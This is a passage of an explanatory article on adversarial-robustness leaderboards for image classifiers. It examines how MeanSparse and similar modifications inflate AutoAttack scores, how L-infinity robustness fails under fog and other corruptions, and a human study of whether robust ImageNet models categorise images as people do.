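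There is clearer evidence that some models resist the attack used to test them better than they resist other attacks. MeanSparse replaces internal values that are close to their usual average with the average itself. This should hide small disturbances from the rest of the network, but it also makes the gradient through those values zero. An additional evaluation used BPDA to work around the zero gradient and produced much lower scores. Another modified network, with a block that solves a differential equation, did worse against images made for the network it was built on.

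| Modification | Original network | Modified, AutoAttack | Modified, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, Swin-L, ImageNet | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |
| Differential-equation block, WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

All four cases showed a gain of 1.0 to 4.7 points under AutoAttack but a loss under the stronger attack. The developers may not have intended this. A team that keeps every change that raises its AutoAttack score will keep real improvements, but also changes that only make the attack less effective. Neither MeanSparse entry on CIFAR-10 carries the warning flag, so an unflagged score can still be more than three points too high.

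In July 2026, *VanillaBench* named MeanSparse models as the most robust on both CIFAR-10 (75.28%) and ImageNet (62.12%), using figures from the AutoAttack column. By best known robust accuracy, they rank second on CIFAR-10 and third on ImageNet, a difference that readers can easily miss.

Ordinary adversarial training has held up better. One research team tested its own networks with an additional targeted attack, which lowered the scores of eleven CIFAR-10 entries by only 0.01 to 0.13 points. That attack resembles parts of AutoAttack, so it could have missed the same errors. Talluri cites a newer attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. Still, the large corrections near the top of the table are for networks with unusual components, and these entries most need an independent adaptive attack.

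### Robust to what?

The more serious objection to leaderboards is that people read a score for one kind of change as a measure of robustness in general. The instructions for the *RobustBench* software include a counterexample that uses heavy artificial fog instead of an attack. On 1,000 foggy CIFAR-10 images, a standard network classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified only 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly.

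Fog is an especially bad case for L-infinity networks. Across many corruptions, one of the stronger ones averages 82.82% on CIFAR-10, well above the standard network's 73.46%, though it is also larger and had more training data. On ImageNet, an adversarially trained WideResNet-50-2 scores 36.09% and a standard ResNet-50 scores 39.48%. An L-infinity score alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing a classifier that has to work in bad weather.

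Other deliberate changes cause similar problems. Talluri tested leading CIFAR-10 models under several norms and reports a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness. Talluri also cites MultiRobustBench, which tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths and found worst-case performance below random guessing. A very strong attack can push any model that low, so this result depends heavily on which strengths the evaluators chose.

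The leaderboard's maintainers warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in a real deployment. They defend the L-infinity test as a necessary condition, since a model that fails under tiny changes can't be robust in any broader sense. That defence is reasonable, but it doesn't justify the common habit of calling the top entry "the most robust classifier" without stating the perturbation budget.

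### Sixty people and 1,008 disputed pictures

One broader claim is that robust classifiers sort images into categories more as people do. Reznik and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with four robust ImageNet models: ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. They needed pictures on which two models disagreed, so they made them with BigGAN, a network that turns a list of numbers into an image. For each picture they chose two models and two classes, A and B, and searched for an image that minimised

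L = −log p₁(A) − log p₂(B)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities from the first and second model. If the first model gives "lion" a probability of 0.9 and the second gives "race car" 0.8, the loss is 0.33. It approaches zero only when each model is confident of its own answer. The search used no gradients. It tried 22 inputs to the generator in each round, shifted towards the better ones, and ran for up to 500 rounds.

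The researchers did this for all six pairs of models and all 56 ordered pairs of eight classes. They ran at least eight searches for each combination and kept the three images with the strongest disagreement, which gave 1,008 images. Sixty people then each chose between the two labels for 168 images, so ten people judged each image.

On images designed to make two models disagree, each model matched people's choices about half the time, from 48.6% for ViT-B to 51.3% for ResNet-101. Each person's choice matched the majority choice of the other nine people 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even on images where all ten people agreed, the models matched their choice 45.3% to 54.5% of the time.

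The way the researchers selected the images explains part of this. The two models being compared always give opposite answers, and the person has to choose one, so each response matches exactly one model. The average over the four models therefore has to be 50%, however human-like they are. A classifier that guessed at random would also score 50%, but these models were far from guessing.

But the selection did not force all four models to score about the same. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one model's categories, that model scored between 85.5% and 87.9%, so the other three must have averaged about 38%. In the real experiment no model stood out, so none of the four had categories close to people's in the region the search explored.

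Images designed to make other models disagree give a less one-sided comparison. On these images, the four models matched people's choices 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Seventeen other robust models from RobustBench that were not used to make the images averaged 67.3%. Two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time, which is a fairer comparison than the majority vote. The 14-point gap between that figure and the seventeen models' average is well outside the margin of error.

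The 67.3% agreement comes from pictures that the researchers chose because robust models disagreed about them. Agreement would presumably be much higher on clear photographs of lions and garbage trucks. The pictures also differ from real photographs by more than the small changes that adversarial training covers, so the result does not contradict the models' scores at 4/255.

Among the 17 models, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree significantly more with people. With so few models, though, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate one. It also included no standard models, so it can't show whether adversarial training made these networks agree more with people. Reznik and colleagues mention an earlier experiment on small images in which adversarial training seemed to help. When an adversarially trained model and a standard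 one disagreed, people tended to side with the adversarially trained one.
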